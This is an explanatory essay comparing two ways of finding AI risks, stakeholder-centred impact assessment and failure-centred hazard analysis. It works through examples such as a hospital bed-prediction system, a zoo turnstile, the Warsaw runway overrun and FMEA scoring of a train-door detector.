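# Approaches to identifying AI risks: impact assessment versus hazard analysis

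## What harm, hazard and failure mean, and why the starting point matters

Impact assessment and hazard analysis are the two established ways to look for the risks of an AI system before it does damage. An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system will affect people and society, which a team usually carries out before deployment. Hazard analysis is a family of safety engineering methods used to search a system for ways it could cause harm. Impact assessment starts with who could be harmed, while hazard analysis starts with what could go wrong in the system, which in the older methods mostly means what could fail.

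An analyst who asks only what could fail can miss a system that hurts people while working as designed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods, gives the example of social media algorithms that companies design to extract and monitor what users do. Those users can lose privacy without any malfunction. An analyst who asks only who could be hurt can just as easily miss the cause. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), describes an accident at an American missile silo in which a single failure in a hydraulic system let a 120-ton door fall, killing five people. A careful list of everyone who worked at the silo would have included those five, but it would not have led anyone to the hydraulics.

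Some descriptions combine the two questions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, summarizes impact assessment as "for whom could it fail?" That wording includes the people affected, but only when something fails, so an assessor who followed it literally would miss the privacy case.

### Harm, hazard and failure

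*Harm* is damage that a person, group, society or the environment suffers. An *impact* is an effect on people as an assessment describes it. Someone may suffer a harm that the assessment leaves out, because whoever writes it decides what to include. The Ada Lovelace Institute defines the terms a little differently, using "impact" for a possible outcome, good or bad, and "harm" for a bad outcome that has actually happened. The institute also found that people in the field sometimes use the words interchangeably, so it helps to check what an author means by them.

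A *hazard* is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A *failure* occurs when a system or part stops doing what it is required to do, or stops doing it within set limits. An electric kettle can illustrate the difference. Suppose it has just boiled and stands at the edge of a worktop in a house with a toddler. The kettle has worked perfectly, but it is a hazard until somebody moves it or the water cools. If the heating element burns out while the water is still cold, the kettle has failed but harms nobody.

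The first kettle is dangerous partly because of the toddler. Leveson (2026) makes the same point in *Safety-III* with a gun. A gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is unsafe to fire in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both places. An engineer can therefore measure a part's reliability on a test bench, but has to know its surroundings before calling it safe.

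NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander is another example of a hazard without a failure. According to Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, each component worked as specified, and the loss came from the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. Leveson adds, as an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a count, that the software operates exactly as intended in most software-related accidents. If that is right, making software better at meeting its specification will do little for safety. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A tank built to withstand a higher pressure will rupture less often, but when it does rupture, it may do so at that higher pressure and cause more damage.

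Some definitions of "hazard" are broader than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international vocabulary, in which a hazard has an inherent capacity to harm, as high voltage does. In that vocabulary, poor data or unclear authority over a decision is another kind of "risk source", which gives rise to risk without being harmful in itself. The broader definition of a hazard, any condition that can lead to harm, suits software better because few parts of a program are inherently dangerous.

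A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must or must not do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives two examples for a self-driving car. The first describes what the car is for: it shall get into the right lane for an approaching turn. The second protects other people from the car by requiring that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

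Requirements engineering means finding out what stakeholders (everyone who uses, runs or is affected by a system) need from it and turning those needs into statements that designers can build to and test against. Impact assessment and hazard analysis both provide input to this work, because an identified danger seldom changes a design until it becomes a requirement.

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have confused the two kinds of requirement. Many of them treat a system as safe when it is "aligned", meaning that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf sees alignment as one more statement of what the system should do, and harm can come from the intention itself as well as from failed attempts to carry it out. Well-meant specifications have produced unforeseen dangers in safety-critical systems before, and Khlaaf argues that the scale and complexity of AI systems make this more likely.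 Even if alignment is defined to include not hurting bystanders, someone still has to look for these dangers.

### Finding a risk, rating it and managing it

A *risk* is a possible harm considered together with its probability and severity. This is close to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards, and the European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability under uncertainty instead, and that in finance it may mean uncertainty about returns. Even within AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute advises readers to ask whose risk an assessment is about, because a technology company may mean risk to its own revenue or reputation.

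Ziosi and colleagues, who work from the international standards, divide risk management into stages. Planning is followed by *identification*, which means finding and describing risks, their sources and their possible consequences. *Analysis* estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. *Evaluation* compares those estimates with criteria fixed in advance to decide which risks are acceptable, and *mitigation* reduces the others. Khlaaf gives an example that illustrates identification and analysis. The hazard identified is a language model producing text that encodes bias, in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. Khlaaf then rates its severity as "critical", because it could lead to physical or mental injury to several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten.

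Impact assessment and hazard analysis can both contribute to all of these stages, and some methods cover several at once. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), for example, both lists failures and ranks them. Comparing the two approaches matters most for identification, because a team can't assess or control a risk it hasn't identified. The usual order in safety engineering reflects this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as identifying hazards and hazardous events first, then assessing, controlling and monitoring the risks they pose.

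The starting point already shapes what AI companies find, and a company that starts from a model's abilities will tend to produce a list of dangerous abilities. Ziosi and colleagues report that many safety frameworks at companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping to make weapons, and on how it tends to behave. The frameworks are less systematic about where people will deploy the model and what they will connect it to.

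### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters divide risk into parts in a way that is useful here. They treat disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting the people and places in its way. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines three components. The *hazard* is the process or activity that may cause damage. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in the area where the hazard can strike. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes those people or assets more susceptible to damage, such as poverty or bad housing.

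In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) apply this analysis to AI, starting with the example of a volcano. Nobody can stop the hazard, an eruption, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing permission to build near the crater, and reduce vulnerability with shelters and evacuation plans. With technology, it is sometimes possible to act on the hazard itself, as several countries did by banning asbestos. The analysis shows where someone could intervene, without replacing the definition of risk as probability and severity.

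The mix of hazard, exposure and vulnerability varies widely from one AI system to another. A program that detects skin cancer from images carries a serious hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. The risk from a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or advertisement, comes mainly from exposure. Zanotti and colleagues grant that its effect on any one person may be small, but it reaches practically every user of a very large platform. Social robots used in the care of older people have fairly low hazard and exposure, because their errors are mostly social blunders and they work in small, controlled settings. The concern there is the vulnerability of the people they deal with.

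The three components suggest a rough division of labour between the two approaches to finding risks. Hazard analysis mostly concerns the first. The engineer examines a system's parts, functions or controls for dangerous states, and can do much of this with only a general idea of who is nearby. Impact assessment mostly concerns the other two, which are whom the system reaches and which of those people would be harmed most severely. They include the people Clarke (2024), in *Integrating Impact Assessment*, calls "usees", who never use the system and may not know it exists but still feel its effects. This would explain why the recommender system looks harmless to one analyst and alarming to another.

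Impact assessment and hazard analysis overlap. An engineer analysing hazards needs some idea of who or what would be exposed to an accident to judge how severe it would be, and an impact assessor has to identify a hazard before asking who is exposed to it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer form of hazard analysis, even begins with a list of stakeholders and what they value, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains.

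There is also some muddle over whose vulnerability is in question. Zanotti and colleagues mean that of the people or assets exposed. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise counts ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the attributes that matter, and adds a fourth component, response, which takes in preventive measures. But *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), a review of existing frameworks, places vulnerability in the AI system and its related artifacts. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) leans the same way. It uses the equation

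Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

and gives research on robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand attacks and unusual situations, the job of reducing vulnerability. The equation itself is harmless enough. It makes risk zero when any factor is zero, which agrees with the view of Zanotti and colleagues that there is no risk where nobody is exposed or vulnerable. The trouble is that an analyst who looks for vulnerability only in the model can fill in all three terms and learn very little about the people at the other end.

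### Where the two traditions come from

Impact assessment grew out of environmental policy. Clarke traces environmental impact assessment to the 1960s, with the first formal rules by 1970, and places technology assessment in the same period, when Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alerted the public to the effects of the insecticide DDT. The United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. The term "privacy impact assessment" had appeared in print by 1973, in a Californian city ordinance, and was in use in two Canadian provinces through the 1990s. Social impact assessment covered the wider consequences of a project for communities, and human rights impact assessment used a body of rights as its standard and added public participation. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the AI Now Institute introduced the "algorithmic impact assessment" in 2018 to help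 communities examine the claims made for AI systems and decide where, or whether, to accept their use. Canada's federal government built its own version, a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, whose score determines how much oversight a project needs. Clarke criticises government agencies for repeatedly reducing privacy assessments to form-filling and a check against existing law.

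Hazard analysis grew out of military aviation and missiles. Leveson traces much of the early development of system safety, the discipline of designing safety into a whole system, to flight engineers working immediately after the Second World War. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966. The usual explanation was pilot error, but many of the engineers did not believe it. Pilot error also could not explain accidents with ballistic missiles, which had no pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of becoming operational. In one silo, the designers had planned the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile, without considering that a crew might have to lower one. The missile fell the last five feet, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100. Each designer had been responsible for safety in his own part of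 the project, and problems where the parts met went unnoticed. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. The Minuteman programme produced fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the events that could combine to cause it. The Defense Department issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969, and NASA adopted much of the same approach after the Apollo fire of 1967 killed three astronauts.

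Civil aviation took a different approach after the war and kept its focus on failure. Its engineers trace hazards to components and give each component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the rate the regulator requires. Leveson attributes this approach's success partly to designs that change slowly, which makes past accidents a good guide to future ones. Developers of frontier AI have no such guide. Ziosi and colleagues note that experience with these systems is short and that the settings they are used in change quickly. They add that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which are skewed towards the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

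## The case for starting from the people who could be harmed

Supporters of impact assessment hold that nobody can judge an AI system by examining the system alone, because its effects depend on who it reaches and what those people stand to lose. Microsoft's *Harms modeling*, an online guide for product teams, reduces this position to a few questions: who the stakeholders are, what they value, how they could benefit and how the technology could hurt them. The questions cover both customers and non-customers. An impact assessment organizes them into steps and produces a written record that others can review.

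Two published methods set out the steps in detail. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form for the company's own teams, which it also released to the public. Its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains the form using an imaginary hospital system. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) as voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

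### The steps of an assessment

A team begins by describing what it is building, who will use it, where, and how people do the same job now. For example, the hospital system in Microsoft's guide predicts how long each patient will stay, so that staff can allocate beds and schedule nurses' shifts. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records. The team also has to explain why the system suits its purpose and what evidence would show that it is better than the alternatives. Because a smile is not an emotion, a program that infers emotion from photographs of people smiling would be hard to justify.

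The team then lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sorts the list. An *intended use* is one the team designs and tests for, described by its user, task and place. One intended use of the hospital system is for staff to allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing. An *unsupported use* is one the team can foresee but has not designed or tested for. For example, insurers might refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted, or staff might turn patients away when the system predicts a full hospital. *Misuse* includes attacks and honest mistakes, and the guide's example is a staff member hacking the system to change the nurses' shifts. The team also checks each use and misuse against three triggers: effects on someone's legal position or life opportunities, physical or psychological injury, and threats to human rights. Any match goes to the company's Office of Responsible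 AI for review, and every use of the hospital system matches at least one trigger.

For each intended use, the team lists the stakeholders. Microsoft calls people *direct* stakeholders if they interact with the system and *indirect* stakeholders if it affects them without their interacting with it. The direct group includes hackers and even patients who never touch the system but about whom it makes predictions. The indirect group includes bystanders, relatives, regulators and whole communities. The guide has ten prompts like these, and teams should try to find at least one stakeholder for each.

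Some choices about whom to list are difficult. The imaginary hospital team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, because emergency patients may arrive without a medical history, which makes predictions about them less accurate. It leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the system, because it reasons that the system can no longer affect them. Former patients who dislike this use of their records might disagree, but leaving them out gives the team no reason to ask them.

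Next, the team works out the benefits and harms for each stakeholder in turn. A patient with scheduled surgery gets a better idea of how long the stay will last and can arrange childcare. The same patient could lose recovery time if the system allocates beds automatically and a prediction is wrong, or if staff misunderstand the prediction. Patients on low incomes may have left hospital early in the past because they could not afford to stay, so a system trained on their records may predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. This could happen without any software failure, because the model would have learned the records correctly.

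The form also covers failure. For a program that blocks suspicious websites, Microsoft has the team consider both blocking a harmless site, which would lose visitors, and letting through a malicious one, which may harm children more than adults. A question on misuse raises the possibility that a site's owner learns how to trigger warnings on competitors' sites.

### Judging severity and deciding what to do

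Microsoft's template has no rating scale for severity. The Council of Europe breaks severity down into three variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm would be for those who suffer it. *Scope* is how many people it would affect and for how long. *Reversibility* is how fully those people could return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort. Assessors estimate probability separately. They consider each variable for particular groups, because some people would suffer the same harm more acutely or find it harder to recover.

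A harm can rank high on scope and low on scale, or the reverse. The Council's examples of systems with small reach include a local charity's chatbot that tells survivors of domestic violence about their rights and about shelters. Its example of very large reach is an identity-checking platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. Yet a wrong answer from the chatbot about a shelter could put a survivor in serious danger. The Council therefore advises assessors to consider grave harms to a few people as well as slighter harms to many. It prescribes no formula for combining the variables, so two careful teams could rank the same harms differently.

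The Council ranks the possible responses to a harm. The team should first try to avoid the harm by changing the system or how people use it. The next choices are to reduce the harm and then to restore those affected to something like their earlier position. The team should compensate them only when nothing else will work. Microsoft instead has the team copy every harm into a summary table, look for a match among the 17 goals of the company's Responsible AI Standard, and write down how it would meet that goal. If no goal fits, the team has to devise its own mitigation. For the low-income patients, the matching goal is about how resources are allocated. The team plans to compare the system's predictions for this group with those for other patients and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity.

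The remaining decision is whether to build or deploy the system at all. The Council of Europe's method addresses this with a set of "zero questions" at the end of its first stage, before most of the detailed work. Assessors consider whether existing tools or processes would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. If they conclude that the system is incompatible with human rights, both the assessment and the project stop. They can return to the questions once they know what mitigation could achieve.

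Other human rights organisations give the deployment decision similar weight. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers the assessments that EU law requires of some organisations deploying high-risk AI. It sets out a five-phase process that ECNL developed with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, with a separate phase for the deployment decision. ECNL treats failure to consider alternatives, including not using AI, as a sign of a weak assessment.

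Microsoft's template has no equivalent step. Microsoft does require teams to complete the assessment early, typically while defining the product, and to get the necessary approvals before development starts, so a reviewer could refuse. But a team that follows the form goes from harms to mitigations and will end up with a plan for building the system.

New Zealand released a completed copy of the template under its freedom of information law. It covers GovGPT, a 2024 pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about government services. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, notes that the chatbot might give incorrect or conflicting information, but its summary table lists only one harm, biased information. The team answered "No" to all three triggers, including the one that covers access to welfare benefits and services, although one of the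 chatbot's ready-made questions was about the benefits available to business owners. Someone who got a wrong answer might never apply. The team relied on a notice telling users that the answers were not advice. Officials withheld the stakeholder table. The copy is unsigned and has a placeholder where a list of languages should be, so it may be a draft. It is weak evidence about the method in general, but it shows that a team can complete all five sections and list only one harm.

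### Harm taxonomies as prompts

Microsoft concedes that teams often struggle to imagine how their own system could hurt anyone. A harm taxonomy helps by giving them a list of types of harm to consider for each stakeholder. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali use a widely cited taxonomy that Shelby and colleagues published in 2023. The table below gives its five types, each with a question a team might ask about the hospital system.

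| Type of harm | What happens | Question about the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | People lose access to information, opportunities or essentials such as work, housing or care | Do poorer patients get a bed for less time than they need? |
| Representational | The system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group | Does it recognise only two genders? |
| Quality of service | The system works less well for people with certain characteristics | Are its predictions worse for disabled patients? |
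| Interpersonal | People lose privacy, control or well-being, or their relationships suffer | Could a bed plan reveal a patient's condition to visitors? |
| Social system | Inequality between groups deepens, or the environment suffers | If every hospital in a region used it, would poorer districts lose out? |

Microsoft's template lists allocation, representation and quality of service as "fairness goals". For each goal that applies, the team names the groups most at risk and explains how the system might affect them. Separate questions about injury and privacy cover some interpersonal harms. The template has no heading for harm to society, which a team is most likely to consider when answering the stakeholder prompt about communities.

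The types of harm overlap. A hiring program that favours men denies women jobs and may also reinforce a stereotype about who is suited to the work. The overlap matters little when the list is used as a prompt, because noticing a harm is more important than labelling it. The greater danger is that a team treats the list as complete. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Making the Right Thing* that harm is difficult to anticipate even with good taxonomies, because the same system is used in very different social and organisational settings. Some newer tools may help by using language models to suggest specific harms for a given system.

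### Value sensitive and participatory design

Value sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman introduced in 1996, makes concern for stakeholders part of the design work, whereas an assessment form documents it at certain points in a project. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the design work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

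In a *conceptual* investigation, designers identify the direct and indirect stakeholders, decide which values are at stake, and define them. For the hospital system, they would have to define a fair allocation of beds and decide whether a nurse's wish for predictable shifts counts alongside a patient's need for care. An *empirical* investigation uses interviews, surveys or observation to find out how stakeholders see these values and where they conflict. A *technical* investigation examines how particular features support or undermine the values, and develops new features where necessary. For instance, nurses might find it easier to question a prediction if the display showed a range of likely stays instead of one number.

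Designers go back and forth between the three. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) gives the example of a prototype that reveals a conflict of values nobody had noticed, so the designers return to their concepts. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* suggests starting with a value, a technology or a context of use.

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe 14 methods for this work, beginning with stakeholder analysis. Another, "value dams and flows", helps designers choose between options when people disagree. According to *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018), designers drop an option if even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to it (a dam), and may adopt one that a certain portion favour (a flow). Suppose most nurses liked a screen ranking colleagues by how quickly they freed up beds, but one in ten found it humiliating. Designers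 using value dams would drop the screen, even though it would win a majority vote.

The weak point of this approach is deciding who counts as a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that in theory every human being could be an indirect stakeholder. Researchers have responded by limiting the term to people the technology significantly affects, but they still have to decide who those people are. The paper warns that researchers' unexamined intuitions about this have led to severe harm, often to already marginalised communities.

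In participatory design, people outside the development team share in the design decisions. For example, a nurse might help sketch a screen instead of only answering a survey about it, which gives the nurse some say over what the designers build. Participatory design can be combined with value sensitive design. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) does this with design fictions, which are stories or mock-ups of imagined technologies that give people something concrete to react to before anyone has written any code.

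### Three arguments for starting with people

One argument is that harm depends on context, which a test of the model alone leaves out. If the hospital system predicts a four-day stay, a nurse can use that number to plan, but an insurer could use it to refuse payment for the fifth day. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases. Tantalaki and colleagues make the same point about bias, which can have very different consequences in medical diagnosis and in news recommendation. They add that people's roles determine how exposed they are and how much power they have to change the system.

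This is a strong argument against relying on model tests. It is weaker against hazard analysis, because safety engineers also study a system's surroundings, as Leveson's example of the gun in the desert and the mall illustrates. Impact assessment adds attention to differences between people in the same surroundings, such as two patients in neighbouring beds who can face different risks from the same prediction because one of them is poor.

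Impact assessment also lets people question the purpose of a system. Jung and colleagues borrow a distinction from the designer Bill Buxton between "making the thing right" and "making the right thing". They argue that most work on responsible AI has tried to improve systems that somebody had already decided to build. But some ethical problems come from how a team framed its task, and adjusting the model will not remove them. For example, more accurate predictions would not help the patient whose insurer refuses to pay.

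Jung and colleagues tested whether AI professionals would weigh ethical risks when choosing what to build. The participants were receptive, and as a group they could pick out ideas with low risk and high benefit. But they also reported that they seldom brainstorm new products, so others may be choosing what gets built. If a senior manager has already settled on the product, assessors can ask about its purpose but may have little chance of changing it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against assessments that merely justify a decision after the fact. Impact assessment therefore has room for questions about a product's purpose, but finding out how often the answers stop a project requires evidence.

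The third argument is that people who could be harmed, and organisations that work with them, may know things that developers and experts miss. ECNL gives the example of a system that checks welfare claims for fraud. Organisations that work with migrants know that some claimants live in informal housing, hold documents that don't match one another, or struggle with the language of the forms. Any of these can make an honest claim look suspicious. A developer who has only the data may see just an irregular record. Tantalaki and colleagues add that experts can narrow the range of harms discussed, because their judgement may be biased, and that laypeople may point out everyday consequences that experts overlook.

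This seems right, but it only supports assessments in which such people take part. A team can complete Microsoft's stakeholder table without consulting anyone outside the company. The guide calls for inviting colleagues with different expertise, and the reviewers who sign the form confirm only that the team drew on different expertise among its members. The Council of Europe's method goes further by having assessors reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they can see and by including a separate stage for engaging with those affected, but the organisation decides whether to run that stage. A company could therefore follow either method and learn nothing that its own staff did not already know. Whether participation works well when it happens is a separate question.

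### The objection from engineering

Safety engineers object that an impact assessment names harms without tracing what would cause them or which controls should prevent them. When a patient loses a bed too early, the cause might be a model trained on unrepresentative records, a screen that hides how uncertain the prediction is, or a nurse who has the authority to overrule the system but no time to do so. Each cause calls for a different remedy. An assessor who writes "inaccurate prediction compromises recovery" and proposes human oversight has not identified which cause applies. Adding a button to overrule the system will not help if the problem is the nurse's workload.

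The published methods give this objection some support. The Council of Europe describes its risk factors as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, and states that they are not necessarily causes. A later stage of its method addresses how each harm could come about, but through open-ended exploration, with no procedure for tracing the chain of events. Microsoft's questions about failure and oversight are closer to engineering, but the team must still work out how to trace that chain. Tantalaki and colleagues, who favour starting from stakeholders, accept that preventing harms requires understanding their origins as well as categorising them.

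Tantalaki and colleagues respond by connecting harms to earlier decisions. They consider five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, from training data that leave out part of the population to the use of a finished model in a setting it was not designed for. They turn each bias into a *vignette*, a short hypothetical scenario, and ask human participants and a language model which harms could follow. The answers go into a grid with stakeholders in the rows, biases in the columns and possible harms in the cells. When they tried this on disease diagnosis and hiring, the links between biases and harms varied with the context.

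Unlike a plain list of harms, the grid shows developers where to look for causes. But it records what people judged plausible, which is weaker than evidence of a cause. It also goes no further than identifying the bias. A hospital might learn from it that unrepresentative records could deprive poorer patients of beds, but still not know who should catch the error or whether they would be warned in time.

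Defenders of impact assessment also reply that a team can often act before it understands how a system would cause harm. If a system will decide who receives welfare benefits, that alone is reason enough to check its results for different groups and give people a way to appeal. Defenders add that some harms, like the loss of privacy on social media, don't come from a fault. When an insurer uses an accurate prediction to refuse payment, the hospital has no software to repair, and the remedy might be a contract that bars insurers from using the predictions.

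## The case for starting from what could fail

Engineers who start from failure hold that harms come from how people design and run a system, and that a team can find many of the causes before anyone gets hurt. The team works out what would happen if each part of the system went wrong, and changes the design accordingly. It also has to check its assumptions about the world, because software can do exactly what its programmers specified and still cause an accident.

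### The world and the machine

The software researcher Michael Jackson separated the world, where people want something to happen, from the machine that engineers build to make it happen. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that no more people should enter than have paid. This requirement concerns only visitors and money, but the computer controlling the turnstile can't observe anybody entering. The computer receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A *specification* describes what the computer must do, using only those signals and commands.

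Two facts about the turnstile connect the specification to the requirement: each push lets in at most one visitor, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A program that locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins will therefore keep out people who haven't paid. If visitors could climb over the barrier, the program would still meet its specification, but the zoo would lose money. Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

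Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned models, applies the distinction to AI. The book's chapter *Gathering Requirements* puts the rule in a formula:

assumptions ∧ specification ⊨ requirement

The requirement must follow from the specification together with the assumptions about the world. The code must also do what the specification says, and programmers have plenty of tools for testing that. According to the chapter, false assumptions are a much more pressing problem in nearly all discussions of safety, security and fairness.

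A false assumption contributed to the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The plane's software was designed to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, while the plane was in the air. It relied on sensors to detect whether the plane had landed, and the designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have either at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. But the wheels slid on water and the wind kept weight off one landing gear, so neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown and the software blocked the reversers. Because the software worked as specified, checking it for bugs would not have revealed the problem, which someone could have found by asking when a plane on the ground might meet neither condition.

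*Gathering Requirements* applies this kind of search to a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help. The designers might assume that wearers will report their falls honestly, but an embarrassed person may press the button to report that nothing happened. If the developers later use that record for training, the model will learn from a real fall labelled as a false alarm. They might also have collected their data in one network of senior homes, while customers elsewhere have plush carpets that change how a fall registers. After several false alarms, some people may stop wearing the watch when gardening. One simple response to the first problem is to provide separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

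An impact assessor might also have thought of the embarrassed wearer, but the engineer finds the problem by asking what the design assumes, and so knows which button to change. The search has no natural end, though, and a team can't check an assumption it doesn't know it is making. The analysis also takes the requirement as given. If nobody has required the watch to work equally well for wheelchair users, for example, the team may never consider their falls.

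### A learned model as an unreliable part

Machine learning makes the rule harder to apply because a learned model seldom has a proper specification. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down the rules for the task. A programmer can point to the tax code to specify a function that computes a tax deduction. But Kästner observes that the description of a function that transcribes speech is little more than "return the text spoken", which doesn't define how many errors are acceptable.

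Kästner proposes treating the model as an unreliable component. The designer assumes that any prediction may be wrong and builds the rest of the system to limit the damage. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of a driverless train whose vision model checks the doorway before the doors close. Pressure sensors in the doors protect any passenger the model misses.

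The backup should work differently from the model, because a model's mistakes are not usually random. An obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still miss every wheelchair user. A second copy would miss the same people. Even a separate model trained on the same data would probably share many of the same blind spots, but a pressure sensor is less likely to.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a simulated car in which a learned model detected pedestrians and an ordinary program applied the brakes. They varied the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather, and used a search program that favoured scenarios in which the car broke its requirements. They treated each failure as evidence that the requirement, the specification or an assumption needed to change. The design assumed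 that the detector could see pedestrians, but the detector consistently missed children, even in clear conditions.

They then compared repairs. A larger detector was more accurate overall but slower, and the car still braked too late at short distances. In scenarios where the car had previously failed, retraining the original detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in normal weather from 100% to zero. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures helped very little. The researchers also left the detector unchanged and adjusted the braking, so that the car began to slow when the detector was 30% confident and braked fully above 85%. This cut child collisions from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs.

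The braking result supports Kästner's view that designers can make a system much safer without improving its model, although retraining did better here. The demonstration was small and run in simulation, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim to have separated the benefit of their method from the benefit of the repairs. They also had to decide which failures counted. They included 50% fog, which the car could plausibly encounter, and excluded extreme fog as outside its intended conditions. The analysis needs some limit like this, but a developer who sets it too narrowly can exclude real failures.

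### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) gives a team an orderly way to go through the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps, which the train door can illustrate:

1. List the functions. One function of the door system is to notice a person in the doorway.
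2. Identify the failure modes, meaning the ways each function could go wrong. The model could miss a person or report one who isn't there.
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its *severity* from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score its *occurrence*, or how likely it is, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure and score *detection* from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the scores: risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.
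7. Recommend actions, giving priority to the failures with the highest numbers.

A detection score of 10 usually means that a failure is hardest to detect. Some papers on AI describe the scale the other way round, including one by Rismani and colleagues, in which 10 means most likely to be detected. With the formula above, a reversed scale would give priority to the failures that are easiest to notice, so it is worth checking which way a scale runs before using a paper's scores.

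An FMEA normally takes the form of a table with a row for each failure mode. The scores here are only illustrative.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a person in the doorway | Doors may close on the person | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Model reports a person who isn't there | Train leaves late | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Software reading the pressure sensor crashes | Doors lose their backup | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |

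The crash ranks first, even though it is the least likely of the three, because staff might not notice it until a passenger needed the sensor. An alarm that reported crashes immediately might reduce the detection score from 7 to 2, and the risk priority number from 126 to 36. The team could also change the design so that the doors stay open when the software stops responding, as *Planning for Mistakes* recommends.

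Multiplying the scores can mislead because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one failure would kill someone but is rare and easy to notice, and scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Another is moderate in every respect and scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so it gets priority. If the team instead used a severity scale that doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the old 4 would become 8 and the old 10 would become 512. The deadly failure would then score 2,048 and the moderate one 128, reversing the team's priorities even though its judgment of each failure hasn't changed.

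The formula also hides differences between failures. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so very different failures often get the same one. Raising occurrence from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only a ninth, even if each step on the scale represents the same proportional increase in frequency. A sensible team will deal with the most severe failures whatever their product, or leave out the multiplication. *Planning for Mistakes* presents FMEA without the formula and suggests a numerical rating only for severity.

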